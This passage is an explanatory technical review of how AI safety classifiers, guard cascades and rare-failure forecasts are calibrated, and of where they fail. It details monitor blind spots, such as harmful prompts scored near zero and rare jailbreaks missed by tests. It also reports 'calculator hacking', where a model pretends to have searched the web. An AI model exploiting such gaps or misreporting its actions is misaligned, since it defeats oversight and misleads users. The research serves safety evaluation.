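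A threshold can also be too high. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Anthropic uses against jailbreaks. Three systems had thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but they flagged only 0.036% to 0.073% of production traffic. Users don't complain when a classifier flags too little, but lower thresholds could have caught more attacks within the 0.1% limit.

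An operator can watch for shifts by comparing recent scores with a stored sample from the calibration period. Leong tested such a drift detector and found that it raised 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed production traffic unless its own threshold was based on similar traffic.

Correcting a threshold after a shift without new labels is harder. One method gives more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new traffic. It trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and uses its odds as weights. For three of the four safety classifiers Leong studied, old and new embeddings were so easy to separate that this added classifier saturated and its odds became extreme. Every weight hit its lower limit, so all the calibration cases counted equally and the correction had no effect. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before training the added classifier helped. For Llama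 Guard, on one type of shift, this raised by 33 percentage points the share of cases in which the method's set of possible labels included the right one.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger classifier

A second classifier can make it easier to meet a strict limit on false positives. *Agentic Security* (2026) calculates the effect when the second classifier sees only what the first one flags. If the two err independently, their recalls multiply, and so do their false positive rates (FPRs). Two such classifiers, each with 90% recall and a 1% FPR, together have 81% recall and a 0.01% FPR. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, adding the second classifier raises the share of alarms that are real from 0.9% to 45%.

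The gain disappears if the second classifier repeats the first one's mistakes, which is likely when both are the same model with different prompts. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a fine-tuned classifier's scores than two fine-tuned classifiers' scores did with each other. In their combined system, a probe scores every exchange and passes those above a threshold to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In a month of production traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Computing costs were about a fortieth of what they were for an earlier system that ran one large classifier on every exchange, although part of the saving came from newer models and other optimisations.

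The Gemini design uses two thresholds on the probe's logit. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model for a final decision. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. Increasing the share sent to Flash beyond the optimum raised the error again, so the probe's near-certain classifications were apparently more reliable than Flash's on the same prompts. But the confidence intervals were wide, and most overlapped.

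### What a saturated first stage does

The second stage can correct the first stage's mistakes only on prompts it receives. In the Gemini design, the probe decides alone when its score is near 0 or 1, so its mistakes at both ends go uncorrected. In Anthropic's design, the second classifier reviews every high score, so it can correct a confident false alarm. Neither design can catch a harmful prompt that the first stage scores near 0, so the first stage's recall limits that of the whole system.

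Saturation also affects how many cases reach the second stage. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) paired the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 with the 8-billion-parameter version. On one test set, the small guard was wrong and the large one right in only 5.1% of cases. Sending exactly those cases to the large guard would have raised the F1 score to 81%, compared with 67% for the small guard alone and 71% for the large one alone.

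The small guard's confidence did not identify those cases well. Lee and colleagues sent a case to the large guard when the entropy of the small guard's verdict exceeded 0.5 bits, which means a probability between 0.11 and 0.89 (a logit between −2.1 and 2.1). This rule picked out the right cases with an average F1 score of 0.35 across six datasets. A guard with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1 could send at most 0.2% of cases under such a rule.

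Temperature scaling lowered the rule's average F1 score to 0.17, probably because it moved most probabilities into the middle range while the cut-off stayed the same. On the test set where sending a case to the large guard was useful 5.1% of the time, the rescaled rule scored 0.105, only slightly above the 0.097 for sending every case. Sending a fixed share of the least confident cases would have avoided this. A small network trained on the guard's hidden states to predict which cases the large guard would correct did better, at 0.50, probably because it could detect some confident mistakes.

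Ties at the top do less harm when the first stage only passes cases on to a second classifier. To pass on 5.5% of traffic, a probe has to separate scores around the 94.5th percentile. If 2% of exchanges tie at a probability of 1, they all go to the second classifier, which can tell them apart. The first stage therefore doesn't need precision in the last 0.05% of its scale.

That advantage shrinks if the first score also counts in the final decision. Anthropic's system adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives a harmless exchange a logit of 20, the classifier's logit must be below about −24 to bring the total under 0. A first stage with inflated logits can therefore override the more accurate second stage, unless the developer rescales both logits before combining them.

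## Can extreme scores predict events too rare to test for?

Extreme scores can predict rarer events if the process that produces the most extreme cases in a test also produces the rarer ones. For example, a developer who has tested 1,000 prompts may want to predict the worst that will happen in 100,000. Some forecasts of this kind have usually been within a factor of ten of the right answer. Such forecasts fail when a different process produces the events beyond the range of the test data, or when users send inputs unlike those tested.

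### Bounded, light and heavy tails

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. A common method sets a high threshold u and looks only at the scores above it. The amount y by which a score passes the threshold is its exceedance. For many distributions, exceedances over a high enough threshold roughly follow the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the chance of an exceedance above y is

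(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

σ sets the scale, and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). The table gives the chance of passing the threshold by more than 1, 5 and 10 when σ is 1.

| Tail index | Kind of tail | More than 1 | More than 5 | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Bounded | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Light | 37% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | Heavy | 44% | 8% | 3% |
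| 1 | Heavy | 50% | 17% | 9% |

If the index is negative, no score can exceed the threshold by more than −σ/ξ, which is 5 in the first row. The four tails are similar just above the threshold, where most of the data lie, but differ greatly further out.

### How a pile-up near 1 distorts the tail index

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether the tail index can distinguish between language models whose outputs are equally toxic on average and equally toxic in the worst tenth. Four models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings. The classifier Detoxify estimated the probability that each completion was toxic.

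| Model | Tail index of probabilities, top 5% | Tail index of logits, top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.055 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.099 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | −0.179 |

On the probability scale, all four models seem to have very heavy tails, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Three of the four fits failed a goodness-of-fit test. When Zhou raised the threshold to the top 1%, Mistral-Nemo's tail index became −1.01. On the logit scale, the tail indices were close to 0 and all four fits passed the test.

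A single light tail on the logit scale can produce all these readings. Suppose the number of scores above a given logit falls by a factor of e each time that logit rises by 1.

- Near a probability of 0, each unit of logit multiplies the probability by about e. Doubling the probability therefore halves the number of scores above it, which is a heavy tail with an index of 1.
- Near a probability of 1, each unit of logit divides the remaining distance to 1 by about e. Halving that distance halves the number of scores that are closer still. The scores are then spread evenly up to the limit, which is a bounded tail with an index of −1.

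Mistral-Nemo's top 1% of scores reached the upper end of the sigmoid, with 14% of them above 0.9 and 9% above 0.95. Zhou shows that exact ties at the limit have the same effect, because they make up a growing share of the exceedances as the threshold rises. The lower end of the sigmoid explains the heavy readings better than Zhou's explanation, which is again the limit at 1. Qwen's average toxicity was about 0.003, so most scores just above its top-5% threshold were still near 0.

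Converting a score to a logit can't restore distinctions that the classifier didn't make. Detoxify scored a violent threat in a story, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument between 0.9951 and 0.9978, or between 5.3 and 6.1 in logits. The tail of these scores measures Detoxify's confidence that a text is toxic, not how much harm the text could do.

### Why the index needs so much data

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added noise to the input of Qwen2.5-3B, and the tail index rose by 0.28, from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, it rose by only 0.009, from 0.907 to 0.916. A tail index ξ estimated from n exceedances has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√n. The pilot had only 100 exceedances for each index, so the difference had a standard error of about 0.26 and was well within chance. The pilot passed the goodness-of-fit test, but this shows only that the curve fit those 100 points.

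The choice of threshold can also make two models appear to differ. For logits above the 97th percentile, the tail indices of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, enough to meet Zhou's criteria for a real difference. But the difference didn't meet them at any of the other four thresholds Zhou compared, and Qwen's index had a standard deviation of 0.168 across thresholds. Only this pair of models had similar enough average and worst-tenth toxicity for a fair comparison, so the study is weak evidence that tail indices never differ between similar models.

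A small error in the index can greatly change an extrapolated probability. Suppose a developer fits the top 1% of 30,000 logits and estimates an index of 0 and a scale of 1. The estimated chance that a new logit exceeds the threshold by at least 9.2 is then 0.01 × e^(−9.2), or one in a million. With 300 logits above the threshold, the standard error of the index is 0.06, so 0.1 and −0.1 are both plausible values. If the scale stays at 1, an index of 0.1 gives a chance of 15 in a million, while an index of −0.1 gives one in ten trillion.

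### Estimating the probability of a rare output

A language model gives nearly every token a tiny probability, but a developer may need to know how often the model will rank a particular token first. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this in three small language models with one to four layers. They drew inputs from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or hexadecimal characters, and always took the token with the highest logit as the output. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. They then tested estimation methods on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, allowing each method only 65,536 runs, in which plain sampling would usually find no examples.

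Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target token more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose one in 10 million ordinary inputs produces the token, but one in ten inputs from the new distribution does. If each input that produces the token is a million times as likely under the new distribution, it counts as a millionth of a success, and the estimate is 0.1 × 10^(−6), or one in 10 million. One method uses gradients to change the probability of each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find tokens that matter in combination.

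The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs:

- Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit, and calculates the chance that the gap closes.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits the model's final activations, the numbers from which it computes its logits, into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs each part from one input with the other part from every other input. This turns 65,536 inputs into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

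Both importance sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and the bell curve was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, yet the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the model's outputs as random.

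Wu and Hilton measured error as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. The error is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of 0. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have in practice.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave exactly 0 for the rarest tokens. Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of levels that are easier to reach. If a tenth of activations reach the first level and a tenth of those at each level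 reach the next, one in 100,000 reach the fifth. This method was more accurate than Quadratic Logit Decomposition when errors in both directions counted about equally, though the two tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition's high estimates became an advantage.

The new method still depends on an assumption about the tail, because it draws activations from a fitted distribution. In tuning, a bell curve typically gave about five times the loss of a curve with heavier tails. Even with the heavier tails, some estimates were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor match between the fitted tail and the real one.

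### Forecasting from the worst queries

A model that samples its answers may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a certain behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small set of test queries to forecast the highest in a much larger set.

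Their method converts each probability p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

On this line, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the example below, the first two rows come from the test and the others are forecasts from the line.

| Worst query in | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
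|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 12 | 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | 7.2 | 0.07% |
| 100,000 | 4.3 | 1.3% |

A line fitted to ln p instead would rise by 8 at each step and soon forecast a probability above 1. The double logarithm prevents this. Near a probability of 1, ψ is almost the same as the logit. Near 0, it compresses the logit, so raising the probability from one in a billion to one in 10,000 adds 11.5 to the logit but only 0.8 to ψ.

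The straight line assumes that ψ has a light tail, with an index of 0. Jones and colleagues justify this partly by comparing a search through more queries to the optimisation in language model training, where the logarithm of the loss falls steadily as the logarithm of the computing power rises. Ten scores are too few to check the assumption, because a tail index estimated from ten exceedances has a standard error of about 0.3.

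The forecasts nevertheless worked fairly well. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics and measured the probability that Claude models would give a specific harmful answer. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. A method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4. If the 72% and 1.7 figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

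A developer can compute the probability of a specific sentence directly, but a harmful answer can take many forms. Estimating its probability by counting harmful answers among 100 samples creates a new pile-up at 0, because a query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will usually produce none. Its estimated ψ is then minus infinity.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this problem with importance sampling. They alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, but it requires access to the model's weights.

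They also forecast the worst query in a new set, but under easy conditions. They rewrote 309 harmful requests 25 times each, split the 7,725 versions at random, and used 30% to forecast the worst query in the rest. Most requests therefore had versions in both parts, and the forecast covered only 2.3 times as many queries as it was based on.

### When the tail doesn't continue

All the bell curves and straight lines above assume that the tail follows the same pattern beyond the data as within it. Importance sampling relies less on this assumption because it collects examples of the rare event itself, but it can miss kinds of examples that its altered distribution rarely produces.

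*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) provides data that can test the assumption. It measured how often models wrote at least 20,000 tokens in response to prompts of 40 random tokens. The method repeatedly makes small changes to the prompts that have produced the longest responses so far, to reach successively longer ones. For the model Nemotron Nano 9B, about 10% of responses reached 637 tokens, 1% reached 1,267 and 0.93% reached 20,000.

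Nearly every response that passed 1,267 tokens therefore went on to the limit. If we draw a heavy tail through the first two points, with the share falling as a power of the length, only about one response in a million should exceed 20,000 tokens. That is too low by a factor of nearly 10,000, and a light tail would underestimate the share by much more. The long responses probably have a different cause. An ordinary response ends when the model has finished answering, but a model that has begun to repeat itself may never stop, and the lengths of ordinary responses are little help in predicting how often that happens.

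A tail can also contain a group of inputs that the test missed. Suppose one query in 10,000 is a jailbreak that works half the time. A test of 1,000 random queries has a 10% chance of including one, so its ten highest scores will usually come from ordinary queries. A million queries will include about 100 of these jailbreaks and produce about 50 harmful answers. A line fitted to the scores of ordinary queries would miss most of this harm, even though the mix of queries is the same in the test and in deployment.

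### When the inputs change

Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. If the distribution changes but no input becomes more than K times as likely as before, the probability of failure rises by at most a factor of K. With K = 1,000,000, a failure rate of one in a billion could rise to one in 1,000. An attacker who finds one prompt that always causes a failure and sends only that prompt raises the rate to 100%. If that prompt had zero probability under the test distribution, no finite K applies.

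Ordinary rewording can have large effects too. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 had a 5 in a trillion chance of answering harmfully when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. When the request used the word "belittle" instead, the estimate was 0.15%, a rise of 19.5 in the logit. This was the most harmful of 25 rewrites, and such a tiny starting probability is hard to verify. But rewrites often changed the estimates by several orders of magnitude, so a low probability for one wording is weak evidence that another wording's will be low.

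Eshra and colleagues also found that their results depended heavily on the prompt distribution. They built random prompts from the token embeddings of different models. Nemotron Nano reached 20,000 tokens on 0.93% of prompts built from a small Qwen model's embeddings, but on 54.5% of those built from its own. The researchers describe such figures as comparisons under controlled conditions, not as estimates of what real users will see.

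Replaying real conversations keeps the inputs much closer to actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model and has a new model write the next response. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software, and much less came from the use of older conversations.

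Replay is also unlikely to find very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, which is importance sampling again. They add that even this wouldn't be enough if a new model has abilities that the old conversations don't elicit.
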